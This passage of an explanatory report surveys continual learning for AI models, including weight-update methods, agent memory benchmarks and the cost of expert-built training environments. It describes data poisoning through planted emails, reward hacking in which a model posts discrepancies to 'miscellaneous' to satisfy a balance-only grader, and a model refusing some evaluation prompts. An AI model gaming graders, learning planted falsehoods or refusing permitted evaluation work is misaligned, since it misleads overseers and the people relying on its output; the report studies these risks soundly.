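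The training included a large amount of general material alongside the invented news, which is a form of replay. Without it, the models forgot considerably more. The method is also laborious, as 542 facts required about 28,000 training examples. The models learned each set of facts all at once, so the test does not show the effect of months of successive updates. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, nobody has yet tried Synapse on a continuous stream of real news.

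### Eight methods compared

These studies use different models and tests, so their scores do not show which method is best. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared eight methods more directly, testing them under several kinds of change, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Two left the weights unchanged and rewrote the model's instructions or a written playbook. The others included fine-tuning, self-distillation, reinforcement learning and two ways of compressing a text into a small number of weights.

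In the first trial, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then biology. Self-distillation was the only method that left the model at least as good as it had started on all three. It was modified so that the teacher was the model as it stood after the previous task, which pulled the student towards its earlier behaviour. One method that rewrote instructions raised the finance score by almost 40 points, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when the model moved on to biology. With the compression methods, the model forgot less but learned little.

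Another trial tested whether a model could learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 without losing others that had stayed the same. With self-distillation, the model's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partly correct answers. Reinforcement learning did best among the methods that change weights. It averaged 1.6 points out of 100 above the untrained model on the changed facts, without sacrificing the unchanged ones. Rewriting the instructions taught the model more of the new facts but made its answers about the unchanged ones worse.

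Reinforcement learning then failed in a third trial, in which the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. A well-reasoned prediction often turns out wrong by chance, so the rewards were very noisy and sometimes reinforced bad reasoning. Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on later years, where guessing would give about 50%. Few later years remained to test on towards the end of the series, so that figure may partly reflect one unusual year in the markets.

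No method did best in every trial, because different trials called for opposite behaviour. Staying close to the old model helps when the old knowledge is still right and the new evidence is noisy, but it hinders learning when a fact has changed, as the penalty did when task A came to need $w_1 = 2$. Each method weighs old knowledge against new evidence in one fixed way, whereas the bookkeeper adjusts to the case. When a customer writes that it has moved, she replaces the address at once, but one late payment from a reliable customer hardly changes her opinion of it.

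A system might copy her by keeping addresses in its notes, where they are easy to change, and using training for skills that build up slowly. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* suggests that the kind of change should determine which lessons go into the weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise treats the weights as only one of the places where a system can accumulate abilities. Something would still have to sort the lessons as they arrived, and a fact that looks temporary at first may turn out to be the firm's permanent policy. The July comparison used one small model with reasoning switched off, and its researchers warn against reading it as a final ranking.

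### Whether the methods only need scaling up

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that continual learning through weight changes may be closer than most people assume. An "overhang" here means that suitable techniques may already exist and would quickly improve the best models if developers applied them at full scale. According to the essay, it is still unclear whether these techniques will scale.

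Self-distillation provides some support, since it worked better in larger models. So does *Internalizer* (2026), which produces adapters from documents for DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. That is twenty times larger than any model researchers had tried this approach on before. Given only the adapter, the model predicted 84.9% of the tokens in documents new to the system, about 22 percentage points more than without it. This shows the mechanism can work in a large model. But predicting a document's next token is close to recitation, and the researchers have not yet measured whether the adapters help with real tasks.

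Short task sequences are a more serious weakness than small models. A bookkeeper works about 750 days in their first three years. If a system updated its weights after each of those days and each update erased 0.1% of what remained of some older ability, it would have $0.999^{750}$ of that ability left, or about 47%. After three updates the loss would be 0.3%, which none of these experiments could reliably detect. Real losses may not compound this way, because everyday use refreshes some abilities and forgetting may level off, but three tasks are too few to find out. They are also too few to show the loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues saw, which developed over hundreds of tasks.

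Better models may also weaken the case for changing weights. A model that learns well in context makes a better teacher for self-distillation, but it also does better when it is simply given good notes. In the test on the disasters of 2025, retrieving the right article still beat every form of training. Changing the weights has to offer something that notes do not, most likely skill that nobody can write down. Few of these experiments tested for such skill. The medical and tool-use tasks came closest, but they had definite answers.

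The claim of an overhang is plausible for adding facts and narrow skills to a model, which several methods can already do on a modest scale. But researchers have not shown that any of these methods can handle years of learning on the job, even in a small model.

### Feedback, attackers and safety tests

Nearly all these experiments used reliable training material, such as expert answers, true articles or automatic grading. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues leave learning from imperfect examples and ordinary conversations to future work. At the building-supplies firm, the owner might correct an entry that was right, or praise a reminder to a customer who had already decided to pay. The bookkeeper can ask what the owner meant, but a system that trains on every correction overnight would learn the mistakes too. The failure of reinforcement learning on share prices suggests that noisy rewards can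 do serious harm.

Outsiders who know that a system learns from its correspondence could deliberately teach it bad lessons. A fraudster could send dozens of harmless-looking emails over several months that give a false bank account as a supplier's real one, until the system accepted it as familiar. Someone could plant the same lie in the system's written notes, but the owner could search those and delete it, which she can't do with the weights. She could restore a copy from before the attack, if she knew when it began, but would lose everything the system had learned since. Keeping bank details out of training would help with this fraud, but not with attempts to influence the system's general judgement of whom to trust.

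Frequent updates could also undermine the safety tests that developers run before release, as Yejin Choi warned. If 10,000 firms each had a copy that trained every night, there would be 10,000 new models every morning, none of them fully tested. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that much technical safety research also assumes frozen weights. Automatic tests could check each update and reject any that failed, but they would catch only the problems somebody had thought to look for.

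Updating a network's weights can have unexpected side effects. Synapse's largest losses on MMLU-Pro were in subjects such as mathematics and chemistry, which had little to do with the invented news. Models trained by self-distillation sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text..." when there was no text, because they had learned the phrase from the teacher. A firm would quickly notice an odd phrase, but it might miss that its system had become slightly more likely to approve a doubtful payment. A developer could reduce these risks by collecting lessons from many firms and testing one updated model for all of them, but the firms would have to share their records, and the model would fit each firm's work less well.

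### A test at full scale

A convincing test would use one of the strongest current models and last at least a year. The model would do real work at several firms, and training would update its weights every night from whatever happened that day, including mistaken corrections and facts that later changed. Two other systems would do the same work for comparison. One would be the original model with frozen weights and the best available notes. The other would be retrained from the original model every few months on all the material so far, which is expensive but avoids the damage that a long series of updates can do.

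At the end of the year, the researchers would test all three systems on new cases from each firm without their notes. They would then return the notes and repeat the test, to see whether training had added anything that notes could not. They would also measure the model's older abilities, especially those it had not used during the year, and repeat the safety tests it passed before release. They would then give the updated model and a fresh copy the same unfamiliar job, to see whether a year of updates had made the model slower to learn.

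If the model updated nightly performed as well as the one retrained periodically, did better than the one with notes, and kept its older abilities and safety, the problem would be close to solved for work of that kind. If it did no better than the model with notes, updating the weights might still be safe, but there would be little reason to do it. If its older abilities declined steadily through the year while the retrained model's did not, forgetting would remain an obstacle at the scale that matters, even if the results from three tasks had looked good.

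## Whether today's agents get better with experience

A year-long trial would have to separate what a system learned on the job from what it could already do on the first day. If the building-supplies firm's system handles 90% of new cases correctly after six months, it may have learned a great deal, or it may have been that good from the start. A rising score is better evidence but still weak, because the later cases may have been easier. A better test is to run the same system twice on the same cases, once with its history and once as a fresh copy. Both runs face equally hard cases, so the difference between their scores is what the history contributed.

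### The same system with and without its history

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, express this difference as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

$$g = \frac{r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{with}}$ and $r_{\text{without}}$ are the system's average scores with and without its history, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest score the task allows. If the maximum is 1, a system that scores 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it has a gain of 0.15/0.60, or 0.25. A stronger system that scores 0.70 both ways has a gain of zero.

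The benchmark came out in June 2026 and has six tasks, each a sequence of 12 to 120 problems. Agents fix bugs in two open-source programs, track which radio channels are in use, estimate survival rates for an invented disease, query a database, play poker against opponents with fixed habits, and forecast furniture sales. Each task has a hidden structure that an agent cannot know from training but can work out as it goes.

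In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and reviews. The column names are disguised, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and the fewer it runs, the higher a correct answer scores. After question 20 the database changes. For example, electronics prices move to a new column, but the old column stays, with outdated prices. An agent that relies on what it learned earlier will get a wrong answer without seeing an error message.

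The table shows the main results, averaged over the six tasks. "Full history" means the agent keeps everything in its context window. With the notepad, the model rewrites its notes as it works. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and fetches the ten most relevant, and ACE maintains a written playbook. Claude Code compacts long sessions.

| System | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
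| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $32 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. This is clearly true of ACE, which gained less than half as much as full history with the same model and cost more than three times as much, but Mem0 matched full history on both. The tasks also favour full history because they are short. A few dozen problems fit in a context window far more easily than three years of bookkeeping.

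The gain can make a poor system look good. On the disease task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of all, but its total score rose only from −1.58 to −0.78. An agent that gave every group of patients the study's average survival rate would have scored zero. Asawa and colleagues therefore report scores alongside gains.

Later entries have changed little. Snorkel AI, a company that helped build the benchmark, publishes a leaderboard on its *Continual Learning Bench* page. In July 2026 the top two systems there had the same gain, 24.1%, and the top four all used models from the original paper. Anthropic's stronger Fable models appear to have no published score on the benchmark. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers struggled to evaluate Fable 5 on other benchmarks because it refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The best current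 models may therefore learn more from their history than these figures show.

### Why the Continual Learning Exam cannot isolate learning

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks for 89 job roles, each with five levels that build on one another. In one task, a chip team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent first works out which later bug fixes affect the team's chips, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design and checks its security. At the last level, it writes a notice of known faults for customers. To pass a level, an agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, 27 on average. If it fails a level, the task ends and the remaining levels count as failed.

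The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks when given a second attempt at each level after feedback on the first. Across 17 combinations of model and harness, the feedback and second attempt raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

The exam has no control condition in which agents work without their history, so we cannot tell from the scores whether they learned. An agent that never learned anything and had a 75% chance of passing every level it reached would pass about 46% of the levels and finish about 24% of the tasks, almost exactly what the best system achieved. That system may still have learned something, since the checklists get longer at later levels and learning could have offset the added difficulty.

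The rise of 5.3 points is not a measure of learning alone either. A second attempt can help even without feedback, and fixing a fault that a reviewer has named is different from doing the next piece of work better. With Claude Sonnet 5, the number of finished tasks rose from 8 to 23, so the benefit reached the later levels. But both systems that used Qwen3.8-Max passed more of the early levels and no more of the last two.

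The exam does show that the harness affects scores. Six models ran in two harnesses, and with feedback they passed an average of 28.2% of the levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Better memory may explain some of this difference, but so might better tool handling.

The exam's designers suggest resetting the harness before each task and comparing the results. This would measure what agents carry over from one task to another, but not what they learn within a task, where later levels build directly on earlier work.

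### Puzzles, worked examples and a vending machine

The benchmark *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) compares performance on the same problem after different kinds of experience. In one part, the agent reads an incomplete story and asks up to 20 questions to find out what happened. It works through six stories with hints that get shorter each time, and after each it sees the solution and its score. It then gets a seventh story with no hints. For comparison, the same model tries the seventh story without having seen the other six.

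Experience raised Qwen 3.6 Plus's score from 24.5 to 37.1 out of 100, a gain of 12.57 points. The other four models' scores changed by between −3.8 and 5.9 points, and none of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. With hints, Qwen had scored about 50 points higher than it did on the same stories without help, so most of that improvement came from the hints themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest final score, 44.4, but gained only 2.8 points from experience. The benchmark has only seven stories, in four languages, which is a small basis for comparing models.

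In another part, a person teaches the agent a calculation through a worked example, and the agent then has to repeat it with new inputs. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94.0% of the new problems when the lesson included an explanation and computer code, but 6.0% when it included only the answer. The gap was at least 32 percentage points for all seven models.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes models will pick up unwritten skills from a few examples. An agent given the code only has to adapt a method that somebody has already made explicit, but an agent given only the answer has to find the method itself. The bookkeeper's successor would be in a similar position if she had the finished reminders but no explanation of why each was worded as it was. An answer alone can still help, though. On the problems GPT-5.4 answered under all three conditions, it got 56.5% right with no lesson, 73.9% with the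 answer and 95.7% with the full lesson.

In the last part, agents run a vending-machine business for a simulated year. No comparison run removes experience, so profits do not measure learning directly, but changes over the year give some evidence of it. In the version without incidents such as machine faults, GPT-5.4's daily earnings rose from $5.69 in the first three months to $7.67 in the last three, while Kimi K2.6's fell from $5.89 to $2.86. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro repeatedly tried to buy or stock products that did not fit the machine's small slots. It eventually found a workable routine in three of its five runs and went bankrupt in the other two. The agents saw at most eight summaries of recent events at each decision, so an earlier lesson could easily have been missing from what they saw.

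### Faster research with little improvement in the result

Experience may make an agent quicker without making its final work better. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied this in November with five agents that build statistical models, for example to forecast electricity use. Each agent worked through sequences of three to five related tasks, with 30 minutes per task. One copy of the agent kept its conversation and files from task to task, while another started fresh each time.

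The researchers scored each agent from 0 to 100 on the quality of its final solution and on its search efficiency, which is the quality of its best solution so far, averaged over the 30 minutes. An agent that finds a good solution early therefore gets a higher efficiency score than one that finds it at the last minute.

| Model | Final score without history | Change in final score with history | Change in search efficiency |
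|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |

History made all five agents more efficient, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished with clearly better solutions. On average, agents with a history led those without one by 24.0 points after a quarter of the time and by 1.2 points at the end.

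Most of the advantage came from a faster or better start. Kimi K3, for example, produced its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner. When Qin and colleagues adjusted for the time and quality of the first solution, no agent kept an advantage. The agents had apparently learned how to start, perhaps by reusing code, but not how to improve a solution once they had one. This fits the earlier finding that agents did all the engineering on two research questions but showed poor judgement about which ideas to pursue. The strongest models may have had less to gain because their fresh copies already did well. Small differences mean little because most comparisons rest on a single pair of runs.

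In a further experiment on one sequence of tasks, every agent started fresh, but some received written cards summarising earlier experiments. Relevant cards often led to a better first solution than cards from an unrelated sequence. They made little difference to the final result, which was worse for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated cards improved the final result about as much as the relevant ones. Some apparent learning from particular experience may therefore be an effect that any sensible-looking advice would have.

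### How experience misleads agents

In several of these experiments, agents would have done better if they had forgotten what had happened. Without any history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the standard unit of poker stakes) over 120 hands. With its full history it won about 340, but with a notepad it won only 115. This is probably because the opponents' habits changed four times during the game, and advice about a player who never folds loses chips against one who folds often. The notes may have been harmful even if they summarised the earlier opponent correctly.

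Agents also generalise from single cases. In the sales task, an agent decided from one round's results that it had overestimated demand for a bed in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next round it decided it had underestimated demand, and forecast that sales would rise from 321 to 580 over five years. Its overall score had hardly moved, from 0.945 to 0.936, so neither round justified such a large change. Qin and colleagues also found agents applying an old lesson to tasks it did not suit. An agent at the building-supplies firm would make a similar mistake if it stopped phoning all customers because one disliked being called.

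Agents can also make the opposite mistake and keep a belief after the evidence has turned against it. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents hold on to early wrong beliefs even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Outdated facts cause the same problem when the agent isn't told that something has changed, as with the old price column in the database. An agent therefore has to judge how much evidence it needs before changing a belief, and the same agent can change its beliefs too quickly in one task and too slowly in another.

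Sometimes the agent has the right information but does not recognise that it applies. By the fifteenth problem in the disease task, one agent had already seen studies that recorded family history, cognitive tests and other traits missing from the current data. It dismissed the 28 patient groups defined by those traits as belonging to "a different study schema" and gave them all the same estimate. It scored 0.005, barely better than giving everyone the average. Better retrieval could help only if the agent or its harness recognised that the earlier studies were relevant.

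The harm from storing too much is harder to demonstrate. The systems that kept everything did well overall in *Continual Learning Bench*, though keeping the full history roughly halved Gemini 3 Flash's poker winnings. AgentCL, a benchmark that Shu and colleagues published in June 2026, tests agents on sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks in which they can reuse parts of earlier solutions. Qin and colleagues cite it as evidence that retaining experience does not necessarily help. The problem will probably grow over months of work, as agents accumulate notes that are no longer useful.

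*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a test that covers several of these failures. It generates questions from news events, changes to open-source software, and records of how users' preferences develop. Some questions check whether a system has replaced an outdated belief. Others check whether it can combine a new fact with older knowledge, use a new fact that the question does not mention, or recognise that it does not know something. The paper reports systematic failures both in methods that retrieve stored information and in methods that train the model on it, so moving information from notes into the weights does not by itself solve the problem.

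### Notes, weights and months of real work

Apart from ImprintBench, these studies report results only for models with frozen weights. The improvements they report show that a system can get better with experience without changing its weights, at least over a few dozen related problems. This favors the view that long context and written notes are enough over the view that weights must change. The evidence is stronger for long context than for notes, since full history usually did at least as well as the dedicated memory systems.

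In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa and colleagues measured gains on the first problem after conditions changed separately from gains made while conditions stayed the same. Notes did have an advantage on the first measure, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most, though it was slower to adapt to new information. With GPT-5.4 and its full history, almost all the gain came from practice under the same conditions. Written notes may encourage a model to pick out lessons that still apply when conditions change, while a full record gives it more recent detail to work from.

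None of the agent studies tested whether changing the weights works better. Results with answers alone were poor, and a method that builds skills through training might do better, but a model trained on those answers might do just as badly. In the July comparison of eight methods, self-distillation preserved skills better than rewritten instructions, but only in a small model. Cheng and colleagues designed their tests so that researchers could enter a model that updates its weights. To reduce the amount of testing, researchers can have a new method learn from recorded puzzle sessions and replay only the final episodes, 84 of the 672.

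The evidence does not yet include months of real employment. The longest sequence in *Continual Learning Bench* is 120 hands of poker, and the research agents had at most five hours of work per sequence. Other tests cover longer periods in simulated time. *MetaClaw* (2026) describes a benchmark with 934 questions spread over 44 simulated working days, and *Continual-ARC* (2026) is about acquiring skills over "a working lifetime". But simulated time leaves out much of what makes real work hard to learn from. In the 30-day part of MetaClaw's benchmark, for example, each question comes with an assessment of the agent's previous answer, while the bookkeeper rarely gets such prompt feedback.

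A trial at a real firm could still use the same controls as these benchmarks. Every month, the firm would give a sample of new cases to three copies of the system: one with its full history, one with no history, and one with the history of a system at another building-supplies firm. If the third copy did as well as the first, the system would have learned something about the trade but nothing useful about its own employer.

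## What it costs to teach machines skills one at a time

If a copy of the system given another firm's history did as well as a copy given the history of the firm it works for, the system would have learned only what its developer could have taught it in advance. Developers already do a lot of this teaching. They pay experts to set exercises, and the model practises in reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where an automatic grader rewards success. A model trained this way can start work with skills it did not get from text alone, but someone has to choose each skill and pay for the training beforehand.

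### From the accountant to the training run

Suppose a developer wants its model to close a small firm's monthly accounts. A bookkeeper does this by checking the ledger against the bank statement, allowing for goods that have arrived without an invoice, and explaining whatever still doesn't match.

The developer would probably find an accountant through a data company such as Mercor, which recruits experts and sells their work to AI developers. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, applicants to such companies first have a video interview with an AI avatar, and Mercor claims to accept 1 to 2% of its applicants. The Swedish business site Dagens PS reported in September 2026 that Mercor's advertisements offered finance experts $60 to $180 an hour.

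In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), Kourabi and the industry analyst Dylan Patel (not Dwarkesh Patel) describe how software engineers then build the environment, while experts design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify what counts as success. In this case, the engineers would copy an accounting program and fill it with an invented firm's ledger, bank statements and emails. The accountant would write a task such as "close September" and plant some problems in the records. A supplier might have billed one delivery twice, for example, or a customer's payment might be in the wrong account.

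She would also write the correct entries and a rubric, a list of points for the grader to check. A program can check whether the ledger matches the bank's records, but another language model might have to judge whether the note to the owner explains the unusual items clearly.

A model trained with a rubric that has gaps can learn the wrong behaviour. It could make the ledger agree with the bank by posting the whole difference to "miscellaneous", and a grader that checked only the balance would reward it. People in the field call this reward hacking. In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build environments or train models for the research organisation Epoch AI. Reward hacking was the interviewees' most common worry about quality. One founder said that ruling it out takes "many many iterations".

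The tasks must also be of the right difficulty. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. In a simple version, attempt $i$ with score $r_i$ gets the weight

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts. If 4 of 64 attempts succeed and score 1, and the others score 0, the average is 0.0625. Each success then has a weight of 0.9375 and each failure −0.0625. If all 64 fail, or all succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A developer might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, and the accountant would then have to write harder ones.

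Developers can produce many programming tasks automatically. One process that Kourabi and Patel describe started with 450,000 changes to public code and kept the 21,336 that came with usable tests. Few firms publish their ledgers together with the mistakes and corrections, so an accountant has to invent most of the material for accounting tasks.

This method avoids some of the difficulty that defeated the expert systems of the 1980s. The accountant doesn't have to explain how she finds an error, because the model can discover its own way by practising. But she does have to say what good work looks like, which is easy for a bank balance and hard for a tactful reminder. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes how data companies handle a similar problem with slide presentations by hiring consultants and designers to write rubrics and grade sample slides. Grading lets these experts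 show some of the judgment they can't put into words.

Experts may not have time to do this well. Bianet spoke to a contractor whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that overran. An accountant under that pressure might write tasks that are easy to grade and leave out the judgements that make her good at her job. A researcher told Barber and Denain that it is also hard to make sure contractors aren't using language models to do the work.

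### The computing power for one task

Practice can cost more than the exercise itself. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated in August 2025 how much computing power developers would soon spend on each task:

$$\frac{500{,}000 \times \$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 \times 5 = \$2{,}400$$

The model generates 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million, which comes to $7.50. With 64 attempts, the task costs $480 in each training run, and the developer uses the task in five runs.

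The 500,000 tokens were a forecast by Erdil and colleagues, who put the typical length at about 100,000 tokens at the time and expected it to grow fivefold within a year. At the shorter length, the total is $480. The $15 was the price customers paid for output from xAI's model Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues used that price because a developer that trains on its chips gives up the chance to sell that computing power. A developer that couldn't have sold it would give up less.

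They concluded that it makes little sense to buy a $100 task and then spend $2,400 training a model on it, and predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars a task within about a year. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks, so it would benefit if developers agreed. They are right that a bad task wastes the computing power used on it, but they give no measurements to show that a $2,000 task teaches a model more than a $500 one. About half a year later, Barber and Denain's interviewees still put the usual price at $200 to $2,000.

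Physical practice is far more expensive. Kourabi and Patel say a single biology experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars. At $500 each, 64 attempts at one task would cost $32,000 before computing costs.

### When a skill pays for itself

These prices allow a rough estimate of the cost of teaching a model to close accounts. The number of tasks below is a guess. The $300,000 is one interviewee's figure for a good copy of a complex program such as Slack, while copies of simple websites cost about $20,000.

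| What the developer pays for | Cost |
|---|---|
| A detailed copy of the accounting software | $300,000 |
| 500 tasks with answers and rubrics, at $1,000 each | $500,000 |
| Computing power for 500 tasks, at $2,400 each | $1,200,000 |
| Total | $2,000,000 |

Whether this is worth paying depends on how often people use the skill. Let $F$ be the cost of teaching it, $h$ what a person costs per task and $m$ what the machine costs. After $N$ uses the machine has saved $N(h - m)$, so teaching the skill pays only if

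$$N > \frac{F}{h - m}$$

If a person costs $60 for each monthly closing and the machine costs $20, the machine saves $40 per closing, and it takes 50,000 closings to recover $2 million. A firm closes its accounts twelve times a year, so about 4,200 firms would recover the money in a year. There are far more small firms than that, so this is a good skill to buy.

If the machine fails a quarter of the time and a person then redoes the whole job, the average saving falls from $40 to $25 and the break-even point rises to 80,000 closings. This assumes that somebody notices every failure. If people have to check all the work to find the failures, the checking may use up the rest of the saving.

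The rule is much less favourable to rare skills. Fishing cooperatives, for example, might divide their income among members according to each boat's catch, which makes their accounts unlike those of other firms. If 200 of them used the system, it would do 2,400 closings a year and take almost 21 years to recover $2 million. Over three years it would save only $288,000, which is less than the price of the software copy, so a developer would be sensible to leave this skill out.

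Most jobs include both kinds of task. The bookkeeper at the building-supplies firm closes the accounts every month, but she also does dozens of things that come up once or twice a year. If developers paid to teach machines only the profitable skills, the firm could automate much of her routine work but would still need someone for the rest.

Transfer between skills would lower this cost. If training on ordinary accounts taught the model 90% of what it needs for a fishing cooperative, teaching it the rest might cost $200,000, which the 200 cooperatives would recover in about two years. Learning in use would lower the cost further. If a cooperative could teach the system on its own, with $400 worth of corrections and computing power, it would break even after ten closings without having to find 199 others with the same needs.

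The rule compares the total saving with the total cost, but a developer receives only part of the saving. If it kept $10 of each $40, it would need 200,000 closings to cover the cost. Competition could reduce its share further. Barber and Denain report that exclusive rights to an environment cost four to five times as much as a shared licence, and ChinaTalk notes that selling the same product again costs a data company almost nothing. A rival can also train its model on a stronger model's output, which is cheaper still. The first developer to teach a skill may therefore pay the most for it and soon have to cut what it charges.

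### What developers are spending

Data companies have grown very fast, though the published figures measure different things. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, based on financial documents the outlet saw, reports that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that make foundation models. A press digest, 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, instead presents the 70% as growth over the same period a year earlier, which would be a much smaller rise. The digest also says that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors.

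Snorkel AI sells finished datasets and environments. Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* reports, from the company's own figures, that its annualised revenue had passed $350 million in September 2026, up from roughly $20 million a year earlier. An annualised figure scales up a recent period to a full year, so it is not comparable with Mercor's half-year revenue. Sacra estimates Mercor's annualised gross revenue at $3 billion at the end of October.

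Pay for training AI models varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report on advertisements offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to condensed matter physicists and up to $120 to software engineers. Mercor says it pays an average of $111 an hour, compared with $31 for all AI trainers. Its chief executive, who has an interest in reporting high demand, says demand for its experts is three to four times what it can supply. Dagens PS also reports that some data labelers say they earn as little as 3 euros an hour.

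The largest reported figure is for a single buyer, Anthropic. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The report does not establish how much Anthropic went on to spend. Even the full amount would be small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development at about $19 billion in 2026. In *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show*, Muppidi reports a projection of about $235 billion for training and running OpenAI's models through 2028, though much of that would go on serving customers.

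So the price of expert tasks is unlikely to stop a leading developer from teaching common skills. Making enough good tasks is a harder problem. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work, and one founder said this was what limited the company's revenue.

In *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅), unnamed people in the industry quote prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of one user's steps through a task. A full recording of someone at work can cost about 10,000 yuan. Chinese developers have become more careful buyers. They now calculate the return on the data they buy and test how much worse a model does without it. Some have blacklisted suppliers after finding their data disorganized.

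### Does the buying show that general AI is far off?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that if models will soon learn on the job, there is no point in teaching them to use Excel beforehand, and if they won't, general AI is not close. People don't need to practice using every program they might one day need. He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the present effort to the era of expert systems, except that experts now supply examples instead of rules. Millidge thinks the need for so many examples suggests that the models "still lack the critical core of learning".

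Some people answer that developers need to teach models only enough to automate AI research, and that the automated researchers will then work out how machines can learn on the job. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that has defeated people for decades. He adds that an AI researcher doesn't need to make consultants' slides, so if developers pay to teach models that skill, they presumably expect future models to be poor at learning it for themselves.

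But what a purchase shows about a developer's expectations depends on how soon the skill pays for itself. If the model's customers close 200,000 sets of accounts in the first month and the developer keeps $10 of the saving on each, it recovers its $2 million that month. Buying the skill would then make sense even if the developer expected to have a model that learns on the job a year later. Developers are also uncertain when such a model will arrive, and may buy skills in case it is late. A purchase that needed ten years to pay off would be much better evidence for Patel, because a developer that expected on-the-job learning soon would have no reason to make it. The skills that Barber and Denain's interviewees describe, such as coding, spreadsheets and updating customer records, are common and could pay off quickly.

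The purchases show that today's models cannot learn these skills well enough by themselves. That supports Patel's complaint about them, but his conclusion about timing needs more evidence.

Patel also considers the reply that a developer pays for a skill only once and can then use it in every copy of the model. He accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but thinks most jobs depend on skills particular to one company. He describes a dinner where a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel's point was that it would not be worth the cost to train a model for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then again for the next small task. By the break-even rule, a laboratory that looked at 5,000 such slides a year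 and saved a dollar on each could justify spending only $5,000 for each year the skill remained useful.

The main disagreement is over whether such skills need separate training at all. In their February 2026 interview, Patel asked Amodei why developers build environments if models can learn within the context window. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Holds Across Pre-Training and RL*, a summary of the interview, Amodei answered that developers train a model on a wide range of tasks so that it generalises to others, not to cover every skill, and that early language models generalised in this way after training on varied text. GPT-2, for example, could continue a simple numerical pattern although nobody had trained it specifically to do this.

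A reader of *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* similarly argues that, after enough varied practice, a model might be able to enter an unfamiliar workplace and work things out as it goes, using notes. The reader also suggests that a developer's AI systems could find out which skills customers need, build the environments and train the next model. Each skill might take a thousand times as much data as a person needs, but tens of thousands of copies of the model could collect it. The reader admits that this would not work for skills such as winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. It also would not work for a skill that only a few firms use.

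### How far trained skills carry over

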